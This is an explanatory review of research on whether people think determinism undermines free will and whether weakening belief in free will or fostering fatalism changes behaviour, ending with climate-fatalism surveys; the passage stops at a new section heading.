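Murray and Nahmias (2012), in *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions*, studied whether people think that beliefs and decisions still affect what happens if determinism is true. Each participant read one of two descriptions of a deterministic universe. In the first, earlier events completely cause everything that happens. For example, John decides to have French fries at lunch, and given the past, "it had to happen" that he would. In the second, a universe restarts repeatedly from the same conditions, with the same laws of nature, and everyone in it makes the same decisions every time.

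Neither description implies that John's wishes do nothing. He presumably has fries because he likes them, and his liking them has causes too.

Participants then rated seven statements. Three were about whether people in that universe could have free will, be fully responsible and deserve blame. The other four tested for bypassing by stating that a person's decisions, wants and beliefs have no effect on what the person ends up doing, and that people have no control over what they do.

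In *The Lesson of Bypassing*, Rose and Nichols report that 66% of those who read about John gave bypassing answers, which imply that what people want has no effect on what they do. Across both descriptions, bypassing correlated at −0.73 with belief that people could be free and responsible, so the two sets of answers shared about 54% of their variation. Murray and Nahmias concluded that many people who seem to think determinism rules out free will have misunderstood determinism. Even compatibilists would agree that nobody would be free if what people wanted had no effect on what they did.

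The statement about control is a poor test, because a free will sceptic who understands determinism might agree with it. Agreement that a person's wants have no effect is harder to explain that way. A resident who believed that about her neighbours would see no point in persuading them that the river is dangerous.

### Which judgement comes first

Rose and Nichols accept that people give these answers but think they reason in the opposite order. On their account, people first decide that nobody in John's universe has free will, and then infer that decisions there have no effect. The correlation between the two judgments can't show which one causes the other. Murray and Nahmias had used a statistical method that assumes a causal direction, and when they later tried the opposite direction, it fitted their data too.

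Rose and Nichols compared the two accounts with a stricter method in a new study of 60 people. The model in which denial of free will comes first fitted the answers well, and the other clearly did not. But 60 people is a small sample for choosing between causal models.

Rose and Nichols's next study is more informative because it addresses a puzzle about bypassing. In earlier research, people who had read about a determined universe still said that a volcano's eruption depends on the physical processes before it, that a computer's programs and data affect what it does, and that emotions affect facial expressions. They evidently didn't think that everything in such a universe happens regardless of its causes. Rose and Nichols suspected that the puzzle arose from people's idea of a decision.

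In one study, 95 people answered questions about one of three events in a determined universe. They rated, from 1 to 7, a statement that the event's obvious cause makes no difference, for example that the earth's shaking has no effect on whether trees fall. They also said whether events of that kind happen in that universe at all.

| Event in the story | Average agreement that the cause has no effect | Share who said such events don't happen there |
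|---|---|---|
| John decides to have French fries | 4.75 | 47% |
| John adds 39 and 6 in his head | 3.50 | 12% |
| An earthquake knocks over a tree | 2.00 | 0% |

Nearly half of those who read about the fries denied that people in that universe make decisions, even though the story said that John had made one. Those who denied this were also more likely to say that thoughts and wants have no effect. Rose and Nichols suggest that many people think a real decision has to be undetermined, and that they agree with the bypassing statement to express this view. One weakness is that the researchers excluded 63 of the original 158 participants, most of them presumably for failing simple questions about the story.

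The best evidence for Murray and Nahmias's account comes from an experiment that added an explicit denial of bypassing to the description. The share of people giving bypassing answers about John's universe fell from 66% to 49%, and participants became more willing to say that people there could be free and responsible. This is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed what people read. Yet about half still gave bypassing answers just after reading that bypassing did not occur. Telling people that decisions have effects also implies that there are decisions, so the result does not rule out Rose and Nichols's account.

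The dispute affects how to teach the philosophers' reply. If Murray and Nahmias are right, many people will see their mistake once a teacher explains that a causally determined vote still gets a wall built. If Rose and Nichols are right, the teacher has the harder task of first persuading them that such a vote is a real decision.

Knobe (2025), in *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, describes another finding relevant to effort. People think someone in a determined universe could crave ice cream and give in, but could not crave it and resist. This is close to what the psychologists who warned about determinism feared. A resident who had just read Crick might think her brain could make her stay in bed on Saturday but could not make her get up and fill sandbags.

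### Readers who put chance back in

Many people make the opposite mistake. In *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics*, Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues analysed the answers of 1,296 people who had read about determined universes. In one story, a supercomputer has complete information about the laws of nature and the state of the world, and its predictions are always correct. Twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, it predicts the minute at which he will rob a bank. In other versions, Jeremy saves a child, a robot takes his place, or the universe starts over repeatedly.

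Everyone in the analysis had correctly agreed with a statement of the story's deterministic features. They then rated the chance, from 0 to 100, that Jeremy or the robot would do something different. The right answer was 0, but half of those who read about a particular act gave a higher number, as did 64% of those whose story mentioned none. People who gave a higher number were more likely to say that Jeremy had free will.

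Nadelhoffer and colleagues use the term "intrusion" for mistakes that readers make about a deterministic story because they believe human choices are undetermined. The measure is strict because even a rating of 1 out of 100 counts as a mistake. 66% of participants thought the scenarios were impossible, so some may have answered with a more believable world in mind.

Intrusion may also help explain why people often don't worry about threats to free will. *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will* describes a study in which about four in five people said that brain scanners that could predict decisions would not rule out free will or responsibility. Some may have been compatibilists, while others may have assumed that people could still make a choice the scanner hadn't predicted.

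A resident may agree that the past settles whether the town will build the wall and still think the vote could go either way. These beliefs are inconsistent, but they give her no reason to stay away from the meeting, so she is unlikely to become passive.

### Confused answers or conflicting beliefs

Nadelhoffer, Murray and Dykhuis, in *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism*, looked for bypassing, fatalism and intrusion in the same project. Participants read about either John's fries or the supercomputer, then rated four statements expressing one of these mistakes. A typical fatalistic statement was that John would have ended up having fries whatever he tried to do. Overall, 81% of participants agreed with at least one statement that the researchers counted as a mistake.

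That figure probably exaggerates the confusion. Agreeing with one statement out of four was enough, and some of the statements are debatable. One of the supposedly fatalistic ones was that there is no sense in which events could have unfolded differently, which some philosophers who understand determinism would accept. When the researchers used each person's average over the four statements instead, the overall rate fell to 70%:

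| Mistake | After reading about John's fries | After reading about the supercomputer |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing | 91% | 43% |
| Fatalism | 90% | 67% |
| Intrusion | 57% | 71% |

Both stories describe determined universes, but less than half as many people made the bypassing mistake when they read about prediction as when they read that a decision "had to happen". The way a teacher explains determinism therefore gives her some control over whether her pupils take it to mean fatalism.

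In both studies, agreement with the fatalistic statements also did not correlate significantly with belief that the person in the story had free will. People who had thought carefully about a universe where John gets fries whatever he tries to do would probably have doubted that he was free.

In *Do People Understand Determinism?*, Murray, Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer tested whether 556 people could draw three correct inferences from descriptions of determinism. Only 16 (3%) drew all three, and 190 (34%) drew none. In a comment on Knobe's article, Murray says that a fair number of participants in one study agreed both that a person would do something no matter what and that there was a slight chance he would choose not to. Murray thinks this shows that people who have never studied philosophy have no concept of determinism.

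Knobe replies that people, like philosophers, may have real intuitions that conflict. Philosophers notice the conflict and may spend decades trying to resolve it, while most other people aren't bothered by it. Murray concedes that inconsistent answers alone cannot settle the matter, and Knobe says he is open to either view.

If Murray is right, many residents have no settled view of determinism that the warning could apply to, and their reaction to a book like Crick's will depend on its wording. If Knobe is right, such a book could strengthen a fatalistic intuition they already have, but a good explanation could also strengthen the opposite intuition.

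These percentages don't show how many determinists are fatalists. The participants spent a few minutes thinking about an imaginary universe, and many thought it was unlike their own. Someone who has believed in determinism for years has also spent those years making decisions and seeing the results, so she may find it much easier to believe that a decision can be determined and still have an effect.

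### Determinism and fate in surveys

In *Folk Conceptions of Free Will*, Lam and Yeung (2025) reviewed 36 psychological studies with 10,176 participants. They found that people mostly understand free will as the ability to choose in line with their desires, reasonably free from constraints. They found no reliable evidence that people think free will requires a break in the chain of causes, and no conclusive evidence on whether people think it is compatible with determinism. The review deliberately leaves out experimental philosophy, including the bypassing studies, covers research only up to 2020, and relies heavily on American participants.

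The largest study in the review surveyed 900 people in the United States and 900 in Singapore. Belief in determinism was less common among the Americans (31%) than the Singaporeans (59%), but belief in free will was almost equally common, at 82% and 85%. If accepting determinism usually made people stop believing in free will, fewer Singaporeans than Americans should have believed in it. However, large majorities in both countries (86% and 92%) gave inconsistent answers, accepting both a definition of free will that is compatible with determinism and one that is not.

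In Istanbul, researchers surveyed 630 people with a Turkish version of the FAD-Plus. Lam and Yeung report that participants believed in free will more than in scientific or fatalistic determinism, but treated it as compatible with both. So people who believe in fate may still think they have choices. In an American sample, by contrast, people who believed more in determinism believed slightly less in free will.

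In Caspar and colleagues' survey, people accepted scientific determinism more readily than fate. But answers about the two can overlap, as they did in research on the Free Will Inventory. People may infer fate from scientific causes, or some may simply like the idea that events have an explanation. A survey taken at one time cannot distinguish these possibilities, but experiments can help by strengthening belief in determinism and measuring whether belief in fate changes.

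### Miles's charge against the early experiments

Miles (2013), in *'Irresponsible and a Disservice'*, argued that the psychologists behind the warning had tested the effects of fatalism, not of disbelief in free will, in their experiments on cheating and helping. Miles is convinced that free will is logically impossible. He repeats Chrysippus's reply to the idle argument, and adds that determinists may even try harder than other people because they know that nothing changes without a cause.

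As evidence, he cites the psychologists' explanations of their results. Baumeister and colleagues wrote that disbelief in free will may be a hint that "exerting volition is futile". Stillman and colleagues wrote that a deterministic view suggests that efforts do not matter, and Vohs and Schooler wondered whether their students had adopted a "why bother?" attitude. All three explanations describe fatalism or something close to it.

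But the psychologists are guessing what participants were thinking, and their guesses don't show what the participants had read. The day labourers in Stillman and colleagues' study had not read any message against free will.

The messages only partly support this criticism. Vohs and Schooler's statement about "biological computers" need not suggest fatalism, since people accept that a computer's data and programs affect what it does, even in a determined universe. Crick's passage comes closer to suggesting bypassing, because a reader who accepts that her sense of deciding is only a side effect could easily conclude that her decisions don't affect what she does.

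Vohs and Schooler found no sign in their first cheating experiment that reading Crick's passage had strengthened belief in fate. This counts against Miles's view, but with only 30 students the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### How much the messages raised belief in fate

A meta-analysis from 2022 gives a more precise answer, because it pooled many experiments that used the FAD questionnaires. Anti-free-will messages changed the scores as follows:

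| Belief | Change (Hedges' g) | 95% confidence interval | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific determinism | +0.40 | 0.22 to 0.57 | 16 |
| Fatalistic determinism | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.23 | 13 |
| Free will | −0.12 | −0.21 to −0.04 | 46 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, about 66% of people who had read or watched an anti-free-will message would score above the comparison group's average on scientific determinism, and about 55% would score above its average on belief in fate. Both figures would be 50% if the messages had no effect. The difference between the two increases is statistically significant.

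Miles's charge is therefore too strong. If the experiments had mainly taught people fatalism, belief in fate should have risen at least as much as belief in scientific causes, but it rose only about a third as much. The result also counts against the idea that people who become more convinced of determinism usually become fatalists too.

Miles still has a point, because on these questionnaires the messages strengthened belief in fate about as much as they weakened belief in free will. Other questionnaires found larger falls in belief in free will, but the rise in fatalism is big enough to make any single experiment hard to interpret. If people help less after reading Crick, it may be because they doubt free will or because they have become a little more fatalistic. Researchers could separate these two explanations by giving some participants the usual text and others the same text with an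 explanation that decisions still have effects, much as Murray and Nahmias did.

The averages don't show why belief in fate rose. Some readers may have inferred fatalism from determinism, while others may have picked it up from hints in the text. The averages also don't show how the increase was distributed. A g of 0.13 could mean that everyone became very slightly more fatalistic, or that about one in eight people moved by a full standard deviation and the rest did not change. The first pattern would probably matter little to a town, but the second might make it noticeably harder to find volunteers.

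The questionnaire also measures belief in destiny, which is different from bypassing. After reading Crick's passage, a resident might be convinced that her brain will determine what she does on Saturday and that her own wishes have nothing to do with it. She could stay in bed that day and still get a low score for fatalism because she rejected every statement about destiny.

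## Whether changing belief in free will changes behaviour

Reading an attack on free will may make people a little more confident that earlier causes determine everything they do. This matters for collective action only if they then contribute less, for example by leaving others to fill sandbags before a flood. Early experiments suggested that they might, but most had few participants, and psychologists have since repeated several of them with many more.

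### Repeating the cheating experiment

The experiment in which 30 students could let answers appear on a screen has had the most thorough retest. Embley, Johnson and Giner-Sorolla repeated it in 2015 for a project that tried to replicate 100 well-known psychological findings. They found that Crick's passage made no difference to cheating. This might have been because the participants found Crick hard to follow or because the questionnaire measured their beliefs too crudely.

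*Many Labs 5* tested both excuses. Its 621 participants did either a close copy of the experiment or a revised version with an easier text and a better questionnaire. The revisions made no difference. Across both versions, people who had read the case against free will cheated about as much as the others (d = 0.076, compared with about 0.86 in the original). The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from −0.08 to 0.22, so an effect near the original size is very unlikely.

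The texts also failed to change what people believed about free will (d = 0.064). The project is therefore good evidence that reading such a text doesn't make people cheat, but weaker evidence about what would happen if they stopped believing in free will. The participants who already believed in it least were no more likely to cheat, which is some evidence that disbelief doesn't lead to cheating, but only a correlation.

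Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016), in *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For*, did change people's belief in free will. They had 1,080 people rewrite 15 statements in their own words. Half rewrote statements against free will from the original cheating research, and the rest rewrote neutral facts, such as how much of the Earth the oceans cover. People then rated how far they agreed that they had free will. The average rating was 67 out of 100 after the statements against free will and 83 after the neutral ones (d = 0.64).

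Monroe and colleagues then gave 363 of these people a chance to steal up to a dollar anonymously from someone they thought was another participant. Those who had read the statements against free will stole about as much as the others (d = 0.08). Another 352 people rated how much they blamed a thief, and 365 decided how much of the thief's pay to take away. The statements had no significant effect on blame (d = 0.06) or punishment (d = 0.13). The results therefore didn't support the warning that doubting free will makes people behave worse, or the sceptics' hope that it makes them less inclined to blame and punish. Small effects remain possible, since the confidence interval for stealing reached 0.29.

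In a later study, Monroe and colleagues found that people's moral judgments depended strongly on whether they thought the wrongdoer had been able to choose. Changing people's general belief in free will had no such effect. Residents may likewise care a great deal about whether the household next door could afford its share of the flood wall, and very little about whether anyone is ultimately free.

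Other studies have had similar results. Across five studies, Nadelhoffer and colleagues (2020) found that belief in free will was harder to change reliably than earlier work had implied, and they found no firm link between that belief and cheating. In *Are Free Will Believers Nicer People?*, Crone and Levy (2019) set out to explain why people who believe in free will behave better, but found no sign of such a difference in four studies with 921 people. When professional judges read texts against free will, their belief in it fell, but their judgments did not change.

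Follow-up experiments have also failed to support the idea that disbelief in free will weakens self-control. In a 2013 experiment, people who had read Crick slowed down less after making a mistake, which psychologists took as a sign of weaker control over their actions. Eben, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Are post-error adjustments influenced by beliefs in free will?*, used the same text and task with a larger sample and could not reproduce the result. *Automatic or controlled* reports a later experiment that also found no substantial effect on this kind of control.

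### What 145 experiments add up to

The 2022 meta-analysis that measured the rise in belief in fate also looked at behaviour. Journals tend to prefer striking results, so the team asked other researchers for experiments that had never appeared in print. It ended up with 145 experiments from before the autumn of 2019, of which 95 were unpublished. It then estimated the average effect of anti-free-will messages on several outcomes, before and after a correction for small-study bias:

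| Outcome | Experiments | Effect (Hedges' g) | 95% confidence interval | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in free will | 119 | −0.29 | −0.35 to −0.22 | −0.33 or −0.31 |
| Belief in determinism | 53 | +0.17 | 0.09 to 0.24 | +0.06 or +0.13 |
| Antisocial behaviour | 23 | +0.33 | 0.11 to 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Cheating | 8 | +0.39 | −0.12 to 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Conformity | 6 | +0.26 | −0.16 to 0.68 | 0.00 |
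| Punishment of wrongdoers | 9 | −0.15 | −0.36 to 0.07 | 0.00 |

(The team corrected each figure in two ways, and the last column gives both results where they differ.)

The messages seem to change what people say they believe, at least for a while. However, the figure of 0.29 overstates the effect, because in many experiments the comparison group read messages in favour of free will. When the comparison group read something neutral, the fall in belief was only 0.18. The fall was 0.38 when researchers asked about belief straight away and 0.21 when they asked at the end of the session, so the effect may begin to fade within the hour. The effect was largest (0.79) when people both read a text and worked through a set of statements, but in all of those experiments the comparison group had read the case for free will.

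"Antisocial behaviour" here covers cheating, aggression, prejudice, envy, blaming victims and refusing to help. Before correction, the messages appeared to increase it by 0.33, in line with the warning, but this is more than the 0.29 by which they lowered belief in free will. If the messages work by changing belief, we would expect them to affect behaviour less than belief, because many other things influence behaviour and some people whose beliefs change will go on acting as before.

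### How the correction works

A small experiment can reach statistical significance only if it finds a large effect. If the first cheating experiment divided its participants equally, it had 15 people in each group, and the two averages had to differ by about 0.75 standard deviations to be significant. With 310 people in each group, a difference of 0.16 standard deviations is enough.

Suppose many researchers test a message that has no effect. A few of the small experiments will show a big difference by chance, and journals are most likely to publish those. The small experiments that find nothing go unpublished, so anyone who averages the published results will find an effect that doesn't exist.

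As a result, smaller experiments tend to show larger effects. The team plotted each experiment's result against its standard error, a measure of imprecision that shrinks as more people take part, and fitted a line through the points. It then used the line to estimate the effect in an experiment so large that its standard error was zero. The second version of the correction uses the square of the standard error, which bends the line into a curve.

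For antisocial behaviour, the line relating effect size to standard error was steep enough to predict an effect about 0.9 higher in an experiment with 15 people per group than in one with 310 per group. Extending the line to a standard error of zero removed the whole effect, and so did extending the curve. The effect on belief in free will shows no such pattern, and the correction hardly changes the estimate.

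The zeros are less exact than they look. Both methods can overcorrect and turn a positive effect negative. The team recorded any such result as 0.00, which is probably why that figure appears so often. The corrections for cheating, conformity and punishment are also unreliable because each is based on only six to nine experiments. Small experiments can also differ from large ones for legitimate reasons. For example, students may take Crick more seriously when a researcher is in the room with them than when they read him on a web page.

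Published experiments on antisocial behaviour had an average effect of 0.50, while unpublished ones averaged 0.15, which was not statistically significant. Experiments that succeeded in changing people's belief in free will found no larger effect on behaviour (0.30) than the others did (0.37). This counts against the view that the change in belief causes the antisocial behaviour.

### What the experiments could have missed

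The team concluded that there was insufficient evidence that the messages affect behaviour, but added that this does not prove they have no effect. One reason for caution came from a different test, the p-curve, which uses only statistically significant results. If at least some of the effects are real, very low p-values such as 0.001 should be more common than values such as 0.04, whereas if none are real, all values below 0.05 should be equally common.

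The p-curve for 49 significant results on behaviour, attitudes and mental processes was almost flat. It had just enough low p-values to pass the test for a real effect, but failed once the team removed the lowest one. When an experiment reported two relevant results and the team used the second instead of the first, the evidence was stronger and passed even without the lowest p-value. At least one of the experiments may therefore have found a real effect, but the test can't identify which.

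A large 2024 replication listed by FORRT has since reproduced one effect, on how far people explain others' behaviour by their character. The replication had 2,822 participants, compared with 504 in the original study. The effect was small (d = 0.14) and concerned participants' judgments of other people, not their own behaviour. Still, it shows that an anti-free-will message can affect more than people's answers to a questionnaire about free will, and that detecting such an effect may take thousands of participants.

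Messages in experiments are also weak compared with what people might encounter elsewhere. A participant reads one page and perhaps summarises it. People with firm beliefs about free will are hard to persuade this way, and those who are easily persuaded may not hold their new belief strongly enough to act on it. A pupil who hears for years from teachers, friends and a favourite podcast that free will is an illusion might change more, but nobody has tested this.

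The messages also change more than belief in free will and fate. On the Free Will Inventory, they reduced belief in dualism by 0.29, slightly more than they reduced belief in free will. Reading that science has dissolved the self may simply confuse people. These changes could offset one another's effects on behaviour.

### Saying what the experimenter wants to hear

The messages also may not change belief in the first place. People who are asked whether they believe in free will just after reading a page arguing that it is an illusion can guess what the researchers are studying. They may give the answer the researchers seem to want, or be reluctant to contradict a Nobel Prize winner. Psychologists call this a demand effect. It would lower the average score without changing anyone's mind, so there would be no reason to expect behaviour to change.

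Genschow, Protzko and Braem (2026), in *Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs related to free will*, tested how long the effect lasts. The study was a registered report, meaning a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers knew the results, so it could not favour a striking outcome. In two experiments, people who had read a short text against free will still scored lower than a comparison group the next day, and in one of them, also a week later. This seems to contradict the evidence that the effect fades.

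In a third experiment, the effect disappeared when the researchers made sure that participants did not connect the later questionnaire with the session in which they had read the text.

The obvious explanation is that people in the first two experiments remembered the text and answered to match it. The text may instead have changed their minds a little, but they thought of it only when something reminded them of the first session. This makes little practical difference for the town, because residents are unlikely to be reminded of Crick's text when they decide whether to take part. Genschow and colleagues measured beliefs and not behaviour, so their result does not show what people do in the minutes after reading.

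The experiment on stealing may show a hint of the same problem. The statements lowered agreement with the blunt sentence "I have free will" by 0.64 standard deviations, but lowered scores on the free will part of the Free Will Inventory by only 0.21. The question about that sentence came first and made it easier to guess the expected answer, though the question may also have been more sensitive to changes in belief.

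*Manipulating free will beliefs using online video games* reports an attempt to change belief in free will with a game instead of an argument. Players of a game get fewer clues about the answer the researchers hope for than readers of an essay do. Belief in free will did not differ between the three versions of the game, and the data were about 38 times more likely if the games had no effect than if they had one.

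### People who already doubt free will

If reading a page of text can't change a belief for long, researchers can instead compare people who have held different beliefs for years. Although these comparisons can't establish cause and effect, they involve convictions that people actually hold.

The main evidence on helping comes from five studies with 1,467 people in *It Is Belief in Dualism, and Not Free Will, That Best Predicts Helping* (Genschow, 2023). People said how likely they were to lend a stranger a phone, how many hours they would give to an orphaned student raising her siblings, or how often they had helped in the past. Pooled across the studies, belief in free will correlated with helping at 0.14 and belief in dualism at 0.26. Genschow suggests that people who believe in souls may help because they think it is good for their own souls.

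Belief in determinism also had a pooled correlation of 0.14, but it was not significant because results varied widely between studies, from −0.12 to 0.61. If determinists were less helpful, as the warning implies, the pooled correlation should have been clearly negative.

The 0.61 is hard to take seriously. It comes from one of three studies that recruited people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In those samples, belief in free will correlated with belief in determinism at about 0.5 or 0.6, compared with about 0.15 in the two samples that answered in German. In one of the three, people who agreed that everything is determined also tended to agree that life is random. Many of them were probably agreeing with statements regardless of content, which would also lead them to report helping often, for example by pushing a stranger's car. The two German-language studies look more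 trustworthy, and they found almost no correlation between determinism and helping (−0.05 and −0.03).

The correlation for free will also shows why experiments on helping have such a hard job. Suppose that all of it is causal, so that a fall of one standard deviation in belief lowers helping by 0.14. A typical anti-free-will message would then lower helping by:

0.29 × 0.14 = 0.04

Researchers would need about 19,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. The early experiment on helping had 64, too few to reliably detect such an effect, so the effect it found was either much stronger than the correlation suggests or a fluke.

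### Health and daily mood

Correlations are much stronger in research on health, where people, like the town, have to make an effort now for a benefit years away. In *Free to be Healthy?*, St Quinton and Crescioni (2024) ran four studies with 1,172 people. In the first three, belief in free will correlated with regular exercise at 0.53 to 0.63. People who believed in it more also ate more fruit and vegetables, drank less and smoked less. In two of those studies, belief measured at the start predicted the habits people reported four weeks later.

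Belief in determinism did not correlate significantly with any of the six habits in the two studies for which St Quinton and Crescioni report these correlations. So even if doubting free will discourages people from exercising, thinking that everything has earlier causes apparently does not.

One of their results challenges the view that only belief in one's power over the particular danger matters. Among 262 people, belief in free will predicted every habit better than self-efficacy did, and beliefs about what controls one's health did not predict the habits at all. But the self-efficacy questionnaire asked about coping with problems in general, which is different from self-efficacy about exercise. A person can believe she is good at solving problems and still be sure that she will never manage to go running.

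The correlations are also suspiciously large. Belief in free will shared about 35% of its variation with exercise in the second study, but in other research it shares only about 12% with internal locus of control, a much more closely related idea. Participants rated each habit with a single answer, which nobody verified. People who like to think of themselves as disciplined may exaggerate both how much they exercise and how much free will they have.

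Even if the answers are accurate, the habit could strengthen the belief rather than the reverse, as job performance could, because people who keep up a habit see that they can change what they do. Money, free time or good health could also produce both the belief and the habit. Measuring the belief first does not rule out these explanations, since someone who exercises in May was probably already exercising in April.

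*Are Free Will Believers Happier?* (2026) reports two studies of mood. In the first, 429 people in Germany recorded several times a day for six days whether they felt good or bad. Each extra point of belief in free will, on a seven-point scale, went with 15% higher odds of feeling good, even after the researchers allowed for self-control, life satisfaction, religion and politics. People felt good roughly 79% of the time, and 15% higher odds would make that roughly 81%. In the second study, of 952 people in five European countries during the 2024 European football championship, believers in free will also had happier days.

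Another experiment, with 1,053 people, found a very large difference in how people remembered feeling (d = 1.77). One group imagined that science had proved free will real, and the other that science had proved it an illusion. Everyone picked three statements, for instance about being able or unable to override their genes, described an experience of their own that fitted each one, and rated how they had felt afterwards. People who described times when they had been in control remembered feeling better than those who described times when they had not, but that would be true whatever they thought about free will. The researchers asked participants what the text had claimed, but not whether their own belief had changed, so the experiment cannot show that losing the belief makes people unhappy.

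Some evidence suggests that the sense of control is what matters here. Researchers who measured both belief in free will and people's sense of personal control over their lives found that the sense of control predicted satisfaction and stress even after accounting for belief in free will.

### Learning one's genetic risk

Millions of people have bought genetic tests, far more than have read Crick. A bad result is probably the closest most people come in ordinary life to being told that earlier causes have settled their future. If people treat genes as fate, a man who learns that he has a high inherited risk of heart disease might see no point in quitting smoking.

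*The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* (Hollands et al., 2016) pooled 18 studies of what people do after being told their genetic risk of disease. It found no significant effect on smoking, diet or exercise. The results gave no sign that the information frightened people into healthier lives, as some doctors had hoped, or that it made them give up.

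Telling people a genetic test result about one particular ability can affect them, at least for an hour. Turnwald and colleagues (2019), in *Learning one's genetic risk changes physiology independent of actual genetic risk*, tested 116 people's genes, then told them at random that they had either a variant that makes exercise harder or a protective one. Those told they had the first variant did worse on a treadmill, whatever their actual genes. In another experiment, with 107 people, a made-up result about appetite changed how full they felt after eating.

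The people on the treadmill had learned that they in particular were bad at running, which told them nothing new about determinism. This fits the view that people try less when they doubt their ability to do the task in front of them. It also suggests that a town should worry more about an engineer who wrongly says the wall won't hold than about a philosopher who says the vote has causes.

### Giving, cooperation and public policy

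Cheating and exercising on a treadmill are not much like paying for a flood wall. Harms, Liket and colleagues (2017) came closer in *Free to help?* by asking people to give up money for strangers. They had 108 Americans read a magazine article either against free will or about sustainable energy. Participants then made 24 choices about dividing small sums between themselves and a charity that gives cash to poor households in Africa. The researchers paid out one of these choices at random, so being generous could cost a participant up to 60 cents.

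The article lowered belief in free will by about 9 points out of 100 after adjustment for differences between the groups, but did not significantly change how much people gave on average. Only non-religious participants gave less after reading it. Harms and colleagues suggest that religious people feel a stronger duty to help the poor, which protects them from this effect. This is weak evidence, because only about 53 participants were non-religious and they were spread unevenly between the two groups. The paper's text and table are also inconsistent about which group had more of them.

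Research on cooperation is closer still to the town's situation, since a wall needs many people to pay at once. *Believing there is no free will corrupts intuitive cooperation* (Protzko, Ouimette and Schooler, 2016) describes a game in which players decided how much to contribute to a common pot. After a message against free will, people contributed less if they had to decide quickly, but not if they had time to think. If the result holds up, it is fairly reassuring for the town, which will argue about its wall for months before anyone pays. However, this is only one experiment, and small studies in this literature have tended to report effects that larger ones don't find.

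The little evidence on policy tends to support the sceptics. In *A deterministic worldview promotes approval of state paternalism*, Hannikainen and colleagues (2017) found that people who had read deterministic messages were more willing to let the government restrict choices for people's own good. A rule against sleeping in basements on the flood plain would be such a policy. But the video that Mercier and colleagues used had no significant effect on support for redistribution.

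Researchers do not appear to have tested whether changing people's belief in determinism changes their support for policies whose benefits lie decades ahead, such as a flood wall, a carbon tax or a stockpile of vaccines.

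## Whether people who think climate change unstoppable do less about it

Researchers have asked many people whether they think climate change is unstoppable and whether they do anything about it. The belief that climate change is unstoppable is fatalism about a single outcome, and people can hold it whatever they think about free will.

The belief that climate change is unstoppable is mostly wrong. *I have no future*, a 2025 article, argues that science does not support "doomism" and that people can still do much to limit warming. But the belief is true in one sense, because some warming has already happened. A well-informed person could agree that climate change can't be stopped and still want deep cuts in emissions, so people's answers depend a lot on how researchers word the question.

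### How many people think it is too late

For *People and Climate Change* (2026), the polling company Ipsos asked 23,704 adults in 31 countries whether they agreed that climate change is beyond our control and it is too late to do anything about it. On average, 25% agreed and 48% disagreed. Agreement was 17% in Britain and Canada, 21% in the United States and 62% in India. India and Japan were the only countries where more people agreed than disagreed.

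YouGov got a much lower figure when it surveyed 1,126 Americans in December 2025: 9% said it was already too late to avoid the worst effects. This is odd, because avoiding the worst effects is harder than doing anything at all, so more people should have thought it was too late for that. Ipsos may have got a higher figure because it asked people to agree or disagree with a single statement, and some people agree with almost anything. YouGov offered a choice of several views, and 40% chose the one that said the world could still avoid the worst effects, but only with drastic change. The phrase "beyond our control" may also attract people who think climate change is natural and are not worried about it.

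Pessimism about governments is far more common. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that 62% of Americans polled by Pew Research Center (2026) in March said countries would not avoid the worst effects of climate change, nine points more than before. These people are predicting what governments will do, and many of them may think that governments could solve the problem if they tried.

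People also overestimate how many others have given up. Ross's *Are Canadians Climate Doomers?* reports a survey of 1,431 Canadians from late summer 2025, soon after the well-known environmentalist David Suzuki declared the fight against climate change lost. Only 11–12% thought climate action no longer mattered, but respondents guessed, on average, that 42% of Canadians thought so.

| Survey | Country | What people thought | Share |
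|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | United States | Beyond our control and too late to do anything | 21% |
| YouGov | United States | Too late to avoid the worst effects | 9% |
| Insurance Journal, on Pew's poll | United States | Countries will not avoid the worst effects | 62% |
| Ipsos | Canada | Beyond our control and too late to do anything | 17% |
| Ross | Canada | Climate action no longer matters | 11–12% |

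The Canadians' mistake could itself be harmful. A resident who thinks four in ten of her neighbours have given up on the river has good reason to doubt that the town will ever raise the money, even if she hasn't given up herself.

Ipsos also found that in all 26 countries it surveyed in both 2021 and 2026, fewer people now agree that individuals who don't act are failing future generations. This doesn't appear to be growing fatalism, because 59% of people across the 31 countries still want their own country to do more. Many of them seem to have decided that the job belongs to governments.

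### Fatalism and willingness to pay

The broadest evidence on how fatalists act comes from *Unstoppable climate change?* (Mayer and Smith, 2019), which used two international surveys covering more than 50,000 people in 48 countries. Mayer and Smith define climate fatalism as the belief that climate change is unstoppable, together with a sense that one can't make any difference to it. Fatalists were less likely to have changed their behaviour because of climate change and less willing to pay to address it, while the reverse was true of people who saw climate change as dangerous. Mayer and Smith suspected that fatalism holds back even people who are worried, and they found that it altered the link between seeing climate change as dangerous and acting on it.

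Willingness to pay is close to what the town needs from its residents, though people who tell an interviewer they would pay don't have to do it. The evidence on behaviour is vaguer, because Mayer and Smith used a general question about taking action rather than questions about particular acts. They did this because some acts, such as installing solar panels, are too expensive or impossible in some of the countries where the panels aren't sold. This makes the comparison between countries fairer, but someone who changed a light bulb and someone who sold their car could give the same answer.

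Valentini and Hanel (2025), in *Motivational factors predicting pro-environmental policy support and behavioural engagement*, asked 1,951 British adults how likely it was that limiting their own energy use would help reduce climate change, and how likely it was to help if large numbers of people did it. Those who expected such efforts to work, a belief close to the opposite of fatalism, tended to be more supportive of environmental policies or readier to act themselves. So did those who felt more anger, worry or sadness about the climate.

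Valentini and Hanel averaged the two ratings, so their result can't show whether believing in one's own effort matters more than believing in everyone's. They had also planned to combine people's confidence that they could use less energy with their confidence that many others would, but they dropped that measure because the two answers had a correlation of only 0.17. Many people apparently trust themselves to use less energy but doubt that many others will.

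### Telling people that their efforts make no difference

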